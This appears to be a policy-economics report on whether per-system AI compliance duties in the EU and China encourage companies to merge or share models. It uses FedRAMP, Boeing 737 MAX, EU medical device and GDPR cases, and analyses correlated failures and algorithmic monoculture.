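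By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice published in November. Earlier totals are available from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and from Sabio (2026), in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*. Together they show registrations overtaking filings:

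| Period | New filings | New registrations | Registrations as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 | 26% |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 43% |
| January to June 2026 | 240 | 163 | 40% |
| July and August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 52% |
| September and October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 63% |

Registration is the lighter route, though it is hard to tell by how much. The Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, exempts registrations from the safety assessment report but otherwise lists the same materials for both routes, including a privacy policy, blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts. Under the guide, both kinds of application also go to the national regulator, whereas under the national notice local offices handle registrations, so practice may vary from place to place.

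Sabio, writing for a firm that sells help with these procedures, says that registration normally avoids a review of the model's training methods and data, but he advises companies to allow several weeks to several months for it. A full filing typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*, and GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) puts the average in Beijing at two months. Registration may therefore save only a modest amount of time. It probably saves more work, because a company that licenses a model would struggle to document training data it has never seen.

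Many of the registered products are narrow tools. Sabio's examples include a customer-service assistant for the ride-hailing company Didi, a songwriting tool from Tencent Music, a financial assistant from a fund manager and a wellbeing app from a hospital. These companies seem to share models but keep their products separate. Merging these products might not save them much, since the regulator registers "applications or functions", and Sabio warns that adding a use to a registered app may change the original assessment.

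The counts do not show that the lighter route caused the shift. Companies worldwide build products on other firms' models because it is cheaper than training their own. Enforcement may also explain part of the jump in autumn 2026. The regulator ran a national campaign that year against AI services that had skipped filing or registration, so some of the 224 new entries may be older apps whose providers complied late.

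China's treatment of fine-tuning is more likely to influence design. According to Sabio, a company that changes a model's weights will probably need a full filing, even if it adds only a small set of new parameters. A Chinese insurer that wants an assistant for its own policies therefore has a reason to leave a general model as it is and steer it with instructions, which is half of what the consolidation hypothesis predicts. In the EU, by contrast, a company can use up to a third of the original training compute to modify a model before it takes on the duties of a model provider.

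Conventional narrow models, however, need fewer filings. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a generative product needs both a generative AI filing and an algorithm filing, while a product with no generative function needs only the algorithm filing. A company that replaced an old recommendation algorithm with a general-purpose model would therefore need to add a generative AI filing.

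The regulator requires every live app to display the name and number of the filed model or registered service it uses. A researcher could use those labels to count how many models the 955 registered products use. If most of the products run on five or ten models, that would be good evidence of consolidation at the model level, though not of its cause.

### Renting space on an authorised cloud platform

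US federal agencies are supposed to use only cloud services that have passed a security review under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Each review covers one "cloud service offering", which can be a single application or a bundle of services. On the most common path today, the provider finds an agency willing to sponsor it, writes a security plan and hires an outside assessor to test the service. The agency then reviews the results and decides whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can reuse that authorisation.

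The cost figures are still estimates, but they are better than those for the EU AI Act because they come from providers that went through the process. In *Cloud Security* (2024), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, eight providers estimated that authorisation cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million each, with an average of about $1.55 million. Agencies spent a further $12,000 to $706,000 on each service they sponsored.

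Much of that spread comes from differences in what each figure includes. One provider reported about $367,000 and counted only the outside assessor. A small business reported $3 million and included its staff, contractors and infrastructure upgrades. Some of those upgrades presumably made the service safer, so treating the whole sum as paperwork would be misleading. The US Department of Defense objected to a later GAO report on similar grounds, saying it should have separated the cost of authorisation from the cost of adequate security.

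Some vendors avoid part of this cost by moving their product onto a platform that already has an authorisation. *How Knox Systems helps others crack the FedRAMP bottleneck* (Washington Technology, 2026) describes one such company, Knox Systems, which holds 15 authorisations and rents out space under them. Each customer's product runs in a separate account and inherits the security controls that Knox operates, such as a vulnerability scan every six hours. Knox's chief executive, Irina Denisenko, says that more than 20 companies have gained authorisation this way or are about to.

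Knox charges $500,000 a year plus hosting, and compares this with $3 million or more for a vendor getting its own authorisation. On those figures, a vendor's payments to Knox would match the cost of a separate authorisation after six years, or after about three at the average cost in GAO's sample. The price difference is therefore smaller than it looks, but going alone also brings yearly costs for monitoring and reassessment, so Knox may well stay cheaper for longer.

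Knox may be selling speed and access more than a lower price. Its best-known customer, Celonis, is a large software company that had already done the technical work but lacked a sponsoring agency. It got its authorisation within 90 days of joining Knox. For Celonis at least, the shortage of sponsors seems to have mattered more than the cost.

*Securealities*, a report by the security consultancy Coalfire, says that "many" cloud providers have lowered their cost per service by having several services assessed inside one compliance boundary. This is direct evidence of merging in the same industry, and it fits the way the rules count units, but it is weak because Coalfire advises companies on FedRAMP and gives no names or numbers. GAO's data show that about 27 percent of agencies' authorisations in April 2023 were for offerings that combined more than one type of cloud service, such as an application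 and the platform for building others. The data do not show whether providers combined them to save on approvals.

A broad authorisation can also leave customers unsure what it covers. Agency officials told GAO in 2026 that they had trouble telling which services were authorised, because large providers listed authorised and unauthorised services in the same catalogue.

Coalfire also estimates that a provider building on authorised infrastructure can inherit 20 to 30 percent of the required controls, or more. This makes the earlier assumption that a third of each compliance file would describe the shared model plausible, at least for security. But security controls may be easier to share than other evidence. Encryption protects a CV and a credit record in much the same way, whereas a test of how well a model ranks job applicants is weak evidence of how well it assesses borrowers.

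Microsoft's *Risks of Relying on Third-Party Hosted Platform as a Service (PaaS)* warns that a vendor inherits risks when it adds its application to another company's authorised platform. Microsoft sells its own cloud services, so it is not a neutral adviser, though its venture fund has also invested in Knox. One obvious risk is that if the platform loses its authorisation, every product on it loses access to federal customers at once.

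Other vendors stayed away or gave up. Of the 24 agencies in GAO's 2026 review, 15 reported trouble finding authorised vendors. Officials at 11 of those 15 said they had been unable to buy a service, or had waited much longer for it, because the vendor could not or would not go through the authorisation process. The housing department was partway through a purchase when a vendor dropped its authorisation because keeping it cost more than the federal business was worth. Still, FedRAMP (2018) reported that small businesses made up over 30 percent of its providers, although that figure leaves out the small firms that never applied.

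The cost of authorisation may now be falling. *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026) reported in June that FedRAMP had finalised the rules for a faster process, which aims to check at least 80 percent of requirements automatically. In November the AI search company Perplexity became the first to pass the full version at a level close to the old "moderate" one (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). Moderate services accounted for three quarters of agencies' authorisations in 2023. If approval at that level becomes quick and cheap, vendors will have less reason to rent a place on Knox's platform or to put several services inside one boundary. This would be a useful natural experiment, because the price would fall while the unit being charged for stayed the same.

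### A new aircraft on an old certificate

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate for each design, but it can apply to amend an old certificate instead of seeking a new one. Under US rules, an amended design must meet current safety standards where the maker has changed it significantly. Parts the change does not affect can often meet the older standards, and the maker can ask for exceptions where compliance would be impractical. An amendment therefore spares the maker from redesigning and retesting much of the aircraft.

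The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to that certificate. The new model had larger engines, placed further forward, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

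Airlines paid a second charge per type, because pilots must qualify on each type of aircraft. A 737 pilot could move to the MAX after a short computer course if regulators accepted that the two were similar enough. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that avoiding simulator training was a central aim of the MAX programme. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed that training. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

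The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had won an exception from newer rules on cockpit alerts after estimating that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion. The estimate covers part of what Boeing saved by using the old certificate, and the company made it while asking for the exception.

Official reviews disagreed about how much the amended certificate was to blame. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by a panel of US and foreign regulators, found no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents. It recommended that regulators judge every change by its effect on the whole aircraft. But a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as a new type would not have made it safer. On that view, the failures came from Boeing's assumptions about pilots and from gaps in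 what the FAA knew about MCAS, and both problems might also have occurred with a new certificate.

The documents leave little doubt that Boeing wanted to stay within the existing type. But people study the MAX closely because it crashed, so the documents are much weaker evidence that amended certificates are dangerous in general. Earlier versions of the 737 also flew on amendments to the 1967 certificate and had good safety records.

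AI developers could face a similar temptation. The EU AI Act's exemption for systems already on sale ends only when their design changes significantly, so a company might add functions to an old system in small steps and describe each one as minor. The product would become broader, as the consolidation hypothesis predicts, but its tests would still reflect its original functions. The comparison is imperfect because an aircraft programme costs billions, while an AI company can replace a model in weeks. Cheaper replacement gives companies less reason to keep an old design, but frequent updates also give them more chances to describe a large change as minor.

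### Medical devices that makers stopped selling in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and requires makers to recertify existing products under stricter rules. All but the lowest-risk devices need an outside assessor. The maker has to supply technical documentation and clinical evidence for each device, or for a group of similar devices, however many it sells.

In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, manufacturers said a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months to obtain. About half said they were giving the EU lower priority for launching new products. In a survey by German business and industry groups the same year, roughly half of the manufacturers said they were dropping individual products, product lines or whole ranges because of the regulation. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending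 on the device's risk, largely because it feared shortages.

These surveys are fairly weak evidence of how many products the regulation pushed out. The organisations behind them were campaigning to change the law, and companies with complaints are more likely to respond. Device makers also retire old products every year for other reasons, and a survey cannot easily separate out those withdrawals. Still, it makes sense that the products at risk would be those with low sales, such as instruments for rare operations on children, because certification costs no less for a small market.

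Device makers had little scope to avoid these costs by combining products, since a catheter for newborns and a bone screw cannot become one device. Software has no such limit, so a company with several weak-selling AI tools could combine them into one. The device rules also made companies pay again for products they were already selling, whereas the AI Act's reprieve for existing systems should prevent a similar wave of withdrawals when the duties start. Most of the products the Act discourages will be ones that companies never launch, which are much harder to count than withdrawals.

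### Firms that left after the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, does not require approval for each product. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Compliance costs include legal advice, records of how a company uses personal data, and procedures for answering people's requests. Much of this is a fixed cost for each company, so it is hardest on companies with few customers.

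Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to GDPR, and they found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. They mostly compare the periods before and after May 2018. Developers anywhere can offer an app to Europeans, so there was no obvious group of unaffected apps. Another change at the same time, such as a clean-up of the store by Google, could produce some of the same pattern.

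*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and other services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining the most. Both changes had faded in the overall figures by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors.

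Some of the GDPR's costs recur with each vendor. A website needs a contract with every vendor that handles personal data on its behalf, and it may be partly liable if the vendor breaks the law. The website therefore has a reason to use fewer vendors and to prefer well-known ones. A supermarket chain buying AI tools could choose one large supplier over six small ones for the same reasons, even if no supplier had merged its products.

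Neither study examines whether the remaining firms merged their products. They are therefore relevant to the AI Act's firm-level costs, such as the quality management system, but provide almost no evidence about the cost of each additional file.

### Which conditions produced which response

The companies in these cases faced different choices, and those choices explain their behaviour better than the size of the bill does:

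| Response | Where companies chose it | Conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging products | Some US cloud providers | One approval can cover several services, and one company owns them all | Weak: a consultancy's remark without figures |
| Building on an approved base | Chinese AI apps, vendors on Knox's platform | The regulator gives credit for the base, and its owner is willing to share it | Good official counts in China, but little on causes |
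| Stretching an old approval | Boeing 737 MAX | Changing an approved design costs far less than certifying a new one | Detailed official findings on a single case |
| Withdrawing products | EU medical devices, some US cloud services | A product earns less than its approval costs and is hard to combine with another | Industry surveys and officials' accounts |
| Leaving the market | Apps after the GDPR | Small firms cannot spread fixed costs | Large samples, but no clean comparison group |

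Merging products requires three conditions that seldom occur together: the law must accept the combined product as one unit, one company must control all the parts, and the parts must work together. Aidoc's device for eleven findings met all three, since the findings appear on the same scans and the FDA reviews them together. A catheter maker's products don't meet the third. Most vendors on Knox's platform don't meet the second, because each sells its own product, so sharing a base is the sensible way for them to save money.

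The EU AI Act gives AI companies a different mix of incentives. It allows one system to perform several high-risk functions, which favours merging products, but it gives less credit than China does for building on a documented model. Its reprieve for existing systems also encourages companies to keep selling old designs.

For the retail software company, this suggests leaving its existing tools alone as long as possible and combining the few high-risk ones when it has to redesign them. A small vendor whose only tool earns too little to justify a file has nothing to combine it with, so it would have to raise the tool's price, sell it to a company with a broader product, or take it off the market.

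## Causes of consolidation other than compliance costs

Companies also have reasons to consolidate that are unrelated to regulation, since general-purpose models have become better and cheaper, and one model is less work to maintain than twenty. A researcher needs to know how much consolidation would happen without per-system duties to judge the effect of those duties.

### Before December 2027

The EU's duties for listed high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, so if companies have already merged hiring or credit tools because of those duties, they acted in anticipation. Some may have done so, because until late 2025 they had good reason to plan for the original deadline of August 2026. The amendment that postponed the duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A cautious company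 could have reorganised its products by then.

Because systems already on sale get a reprieve, a company that expects the duties would do better to launch its separate tools early and leave them unchanged than to merge them. The Act is therefore a weak explanation for any consolidation of hiring or credit tools between 2024 and 2026.

### General models against specialised ones

General models now often do a specialised model's job at least as well. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes an early example, a set of prompting techniques called Medprompt. The techniques are to give a general model relevant solved examples, have it write out its reasoning, and combine its answers to the same question with the choices in different orders. With Medprompt and no extra medical training, a general model matched or beat models fine-tuned for medicine on standard tests.

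Recent tests in other fields had similar results. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven general models with two built for education. Neither education model came first in practical teaching tasks, such as lesson planning, or in judging what would best help a pupil. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about real experiments, 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent and four science models 25.0 percent.

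These comparisons are hard to interpret because the models also differ in size and age. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found most medical models no better than several general ones, but warns that this doesn't show that medical training is useless. A fairer test compares one model before and after specialisation. Such tests suggest that specialisation can help small models, but that companies can't count on it. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) found that medical specialisation clearly improved models with 7 billion parameters but made a 24-billion-parameter model worse, perhaps because of the technique used to add the medical knowledge. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model understood medical jargon less well than the general version and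 was more overconfident.

The fiercest dispute is over tools that answer doctors' questions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports on an NYU Langone study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two specialised products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. OpenEvidence complained that the general models had probably been trained on the benchmark answers, and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. The researchers stand by their work. They also had 12 physicians grade answers to 100 real clinical questions, which two outside experts found the most convincing part of the study.

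Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. In their study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which product each came from. OpenEvidence's win rate on accuracy was 25 percentage points above its loss rate against GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. However, the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, the company ran the survey, and only about 1 percent of the 12,000 physicians it emailed finished. On questions from an outside benchmark, the margin was 14 points. OpenEvidence probably has an advantage on the questions its users ask, but the size of that advantage is uncertain, and the makers of the general models have since released newer ones.

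Feng and colleagues attribute the lead to engineering for a particular group of users, and do not conclude that general models cannot answer such questions. A company could do much of that engineering on top of a licensed general model and still sell a narrow tool. Better general models therefore give companies much more reason to share a model between products than to merge the products.

Merging systems can make the results worse. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models as agents in single-domain setups and in a general setup covering several domains. Most scored 10 to 30 percent lower in the general setup, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on reasoning tasks fell by more than 60 percent. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are more than a year old, so the loss may be smaller today. A company still has to weigh that loss against whatever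 it saves on compliance files.

### Maintenance and contracts

Sharing a model saves development work too. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, put the cost of training a GPT-4-scale model at more than $100 million. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power, though it can still take a lot of skilled work. For the legal assistant CoCounsel, lawyers and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions. Harvey and Thomson Reuters both fine-tuned OpenAI's models to make their competing legal assistants. The cost of training a model from scratch is enough to explain why they didn't train their own.

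Experience with a model also gives a company a reason to keep using it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-period model to study a company that adapts a developer's AI model for its own customers. While running the product, the company's engineers learn where the AI model fails and how to adapt it, which makes the same model family cheaper to adapt later. The company loses part of this benefit if it switches to a rival's model. The same knowledge should help with a second product. At the retail company, one team that knows one model well could replace twenty separate retraining schedules.

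Customers may also prefer a single supplier. A supermarket chain would presumably rather negotiate one contract and do one security review than twenty of each. The evidence is mostly anecdotal; one US health system, for example, wanted its imaging tools in one workflow. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) points out that switching is costly once a customer has built a model into its workflows and prompt libraries. That explains why customers stay with a supplier better than it explains why they would want only one in the first place. Even a customer that wants one supplier could buy twenty separate tools from it under one contract.

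### Compliance costs against running costs

Falling prices make it practical to use a general model for routine jobs. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Prices fall 75-fold a year soon after a model first reaches a score, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

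Compliance costs are unlikely to fall that fast, so they will make up a growing share of the cost of a narrow tool. Suppose that the low estimate given earlier, €10,000 per system, is a CV screener's yearly compliance cost. Suppose also that reading a CV costs as much as answering one of those science questions, and that a dollar equals a euro.

| CVs a year | Running cost at the January 2025 price | Running cost at the mid-2026 price | Compliance |
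|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | €3,000 | €4 | €10,000 |
| 1 million | €300,000 | €400 | €10,000 |
| 100 million | €30 million | €40,000 | €10,000 |

At the older price, compliance is the larger item below about 33,000 CVs a year. At the newer price, it is larger below 25 million, which probably covers most hiring tools. If compliance costs €30,000 a year instead, both thresholds triple. For a tool that reads a million CVs a year, a steady 13-fold yearly fall from the older price would bring the running cost below €10,000 after about 16 months. (Companies often spend the savings on a better model, in which case the bill falls more slowly.)

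Compliance won't necessarily decide whether the company merges its tools, because merging might also save on staff. It wouldn't save on computing, since the merged assistant would have to read just as many CVs. Suppose an engineer costs €100,000 a year and spends a fifth of her time maintaining each tool, or €20,000 per tool. If a common model halved that work, the company would save €10,000 per tool, as much as it would save on the compliance file. But it could get most of the maintenance saving by sharing the model and keeping the products separate.

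For very busy tools, compliance costs are small compared with running costs. Physicians send OpenEvidence more than a million questions a day, according to Feng and colleagues. Even at the mid-2026 price, a tool with that much traffic would cost about €146,000 a year to run, nearly fifteen times the assumed compliance cost. If per-system duties influence product design, the effect should be largest for tools that few people use.

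### Small models for narrow jobs

Developers of heavily used tools have a reason to choose a small specialised model over a large general one, because it can cost less to run. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* tested the MedGemma family of medical models. MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical image tasks, and its 4-billion-parameter version cost one five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5 percent, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2 percent. It did better than nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders but worse than the best of them at open-ended tasks such as writing management plans.

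A 500-to-1 price gap can easily outweigh the saving on a compliance file. If the small model costs €0.0004 a question and the general one €0.20, the general model costs about €10,000 more a year at 50,000 questions. This is an extreme case, since few companies need the most expensive general model for a narrow job.

Even a very small model can be enough if a company has the right data. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 100 million parameters sorted patients' requests better than a general model seventy times its size. The researchers trained only the small model on the hospital's own data, so the comparison is a poor test of which kind of model is better. In practice, though, a hospital may well have to choose between a small model trained on its data and a general model that isn't.

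Small models also often respond faster, and they can run on a company's own computers, so the company doesn't have to send applicants' CVs elsewhere. Companies give up less capability by choosing them than they once did. In a review of its 2025 research, Epoch AI reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed frontier models by a year or less.

Data on how many companies choose specialised models are poor. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026, according to Xu and colleagues. Some of these are probably abandoned experiments, and the count does not show how many ended up in products. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, estimates that 40 percent of physicians use its tool, according to Spichak. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*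 (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company launched three more models in September 2026, so at least one successful specialist is adding models rather than combining them into one.

The Qwen figure suggests that companies and hobbyists are building many specialised models from one common base. Model sharing would probably have spread about as far without per-system duties. It is harder to say how much product merging would have happened without them, because lower maintenance costs and customers' preferences encourage merging, while quality losses and cheap small models discourage it.

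### How to isolate the effect

A study of product merging should count the functions in each product as well as the products. A company that goes from ten tools to five has merged them if it still offers all ten functions, but has dropped half of its functions if it offers only five.

One approach is to compare companies just inside a high-risk category with companies just outside it. The EU AI Act lists software that prices life and health insurance for individuals, for example, but not software that prices car insurance. Vendors of both can use the same models and benefit from the same falling prices. If H is the average number of functions per product among life-insurance vendors and L is the same number among car-insurance vendors, the estimated effect of the duties is

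(H after − H before) − (L after − L before).

Suppose life-insurance products go from two functions to five after December 2027, and car-insurance products go from two to four. A before-and-after count for life insurance alone would put the Act's effect at three extra functions. Subtracting the two that car-insurance products gained puts it at one, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

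Companies could distort this comparison by redescribing their products to fall outside the list, so researchers should classify companies by what they sold before the Act became law in 2024. Archived websites could supply that information. Product counts should also date from before the Act, because a 2027 baseline would be misleading if companies had already merged their tools to prepare for August 2026. Existing systems have a reprieve, so the effect might take years to appear and should show up first in new and redesigned products.

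Researchers could already study how companies responded in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems. If companies were merging hiring tools to meet that deadline, they should have slowed down after the proposal. Companies whose tools were never on the Act's high-risk list had no such reason to slow down.

Another approach is to compare what the same company sells in different jurisdictions. For example, the Australian chest X-ray tool covers far more findings in Europe than in the United States. This comparison holds the company's engineers and technology constant, but a software company may prefer to maintain one version worldwide. If EU duties led it to merge its tools everywhere, its European and American products would look the same, and the comparison would miss the effect.

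The Act's simplified documentation for smaller companies allows another test of whether compliance costs cause consolidation. A company just above the size limit should pay more to document each AI product than one just below it, so if compliance costs matter, it should merge its products slightly more often. But the cost difference may be too small to detect, and if most small companies make only one or two AI products, few companies near the limit will have any to merge.

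## How consolidation changes the pattern of failures

The retail software company's twenty separate tools tend to fail one at a time. If it merges them into a single assistant, for compliance or any other reason, that assistant can fail at all twenty jobs on the same day. Merging can therefore make a very large loss much more likely, even if the average loss stays the same.

### The same average loss with a worse extreme

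Suppose that each of n tools has a probability p of failing in a given year, and that each failure costs L. The expected loss is npL whether or not the failures are related. How far the loss strays from that average depends on ρ, the correlation between the failures of any two tools. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the tools always fail together. Each tool contributes p(1 − p)L² to the variance of the total loss. Each tool also forms a pair with n − 1 others, and each pairing adds ρ times that amount, so the variance is

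np(1 − p)L²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With twenty tools, each with a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, the expected loss is L a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 0.97L, and the chance of losing all twenty tools in one year is less than one in a trillion trillion. If all the tools fail together, the standard deviation is about 4.36L, and the chance of losing all twenty is 5 percent.

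After the merger, though, the company would have fewer years with any failures. The chance of at least one failure in a year is 64 percent with independent tools and 5 percent with the merged assistant.

Between these extremes, the correlation fixes the variance but not the chance of losing everything. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that three or more models can have the same failure rates and the same pairwise correlations but different chances of all failing at once. The two middle rows of this table are an invented example:

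| How the twenty tools fail | ρ | Standard deviation | Chance of any failure | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 0.97L | 64% | Negligible |
| A shared fault sometimes disables them all | 0.4 | 2.86L | 47% | 2.1% |
| In some years every tool is less reliable | 0.4 | 2.86L | 12% | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| Always together | 1 | 4.36L | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, a shared fault occurs in 2.1 percent of years, and in other years each tool has a 3 percent chance of failing by itself. In the third row, about 12 percent of years are bad, and in those years each tool has a 43 percent chance of failing. A recession might cause a bad year for tools trained on data from better times. A merged product is more like the second row, because one broken login page can stop all its functions.

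### How reliable the merged system has to be

Let q be the probability that the merged assistant fails at everything. Its expected loss is qnL, so merging lowers the expected loss whenever q is below p, the original failure rate of 5 percent. If q is 4 percent, the expected loss falls by a fifth, but the standard deviation is 3.92L, four times that of the independent tools. To match the independent tools' standard deviation, the company would have to cut q to about 0.24 percent, roughly a twentieth of p.

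This assumes that the functions never fail individually after the merger. If each still had a 2.5 percent chance of failing on its own, the annual chance of the shared fault would have to be below about 2.6 percent for the expected loss to fall.

A regulator might still object to a merger that lowers the expected loss, because twenty failures at once can do more harm than twenty separate ones. If only the CV screener fails, a supermarket chain can ask staff to read CVs, but it probably can't spare enough people to replace all twenty tools. If losing all twenty at once does twice as much harm as twenty separate failures, q has to be below 2.5 percent.

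The company may also not pay for all of a large loss. Suppose it can pay 10L before going bankrupt. With independent tools, it would pay for nearly every failure, at an average of L a year. If the merged assistant failed, the damage would be 20L, and the company's customers and their job applicants would bear half of it. At the original 5 percent failure rate, the company's expected loss would be 0.5L a year. It would gain from merging at any q below 10 percent, even though total expected losses would rise if q were above 5 percent.

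A merged system's reliability is also harder to learn from experience. Twenty independent tools, each with a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, fail about once a year between them, so people soon learn roughly how reliable they are. A merged assistant with the same failure rate has a 60 percent chance of running for ten years without failing, so a clean record would be weak evidence that it is safe.

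### When several employers share one algorithm

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that sharing an algorithm can do harm even in normal conditions, without the sudden shock that people usually worry about. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's more accurate ranking, which is the same for both firms.

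If both use the vendor, whichever firm hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it had ranked the candidates itself, it would have had a fresh opinion about who was best. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either is still better on average than its second choice.
- A firm hiring second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

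Under these assumptions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose, even though the two hires would be better on average if neither firm used it. This happens only if the algorithm's advantage in accuracy is fairly small, because a nearly perfect ranking would pick the two best candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

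The theorem concerns many firms using one algorithm for the same job, so it applies more to the retail company's customers than to the company itself. Supermarkets that all buy the company's CV screener may compete for the same few applicants and overlook others, whether the screener is a separate product or part of an assistant.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) study how monoculture affects applicants. They use "systemic failure" to mean that every system a person deals with fails that person, for example when every employer's software rejects the same CV. They compare the observed rate of systemic failure with the rate expected by chance. If two tools each fail 5 percent of people independently, 0.25 percent of people would be failed by both. If the observed rate is 2.5 percent, systemic failure is 10 times as common as chance would predict.

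Their experiments also cover models that do different tasks, so they are the closest test of the retail company's plans. Training models on the same data usually raised the ratio. Building them on the same general model had mixed effects. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch for each task shared more failures than versions of a common model. On four text-sorting tasks, fine-tuning the common model for each task led to fewer shared failures than leaving it unchanged and training a simple classifier on top. A company might therefore keep failures more separate by fine-tuning its shared model for each job. But the experiments used small models from before ChatGPT and did not test prompting.

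### Different companies' models make the same mistakes

A customer could try to avoid shared failures by buying tools that run on different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from more than 350 models to test whether they really differ. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

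Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty employers had chosen at random, fewer than 1 percent of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When the employers used twenty different language models, about 20 percent got none. If they had all used the same model for the same job, 75 percent would have got none, since every employer would have interviewed the same quarter.

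Some of those applicants may simply have been unsuitable. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make the more basic objection that interviews matter much less than jobs. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, however many algorithms employers use. The runner-up at one firm can be the next firm's first choice. When Kim and colleagues limited each employer to one hire, the applicants who found jobs ended up at employers they liked more if all the employers used the same model.

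Later measurements also found strongly related errors:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of items.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
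- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, and the best single model on 90.5 percent.
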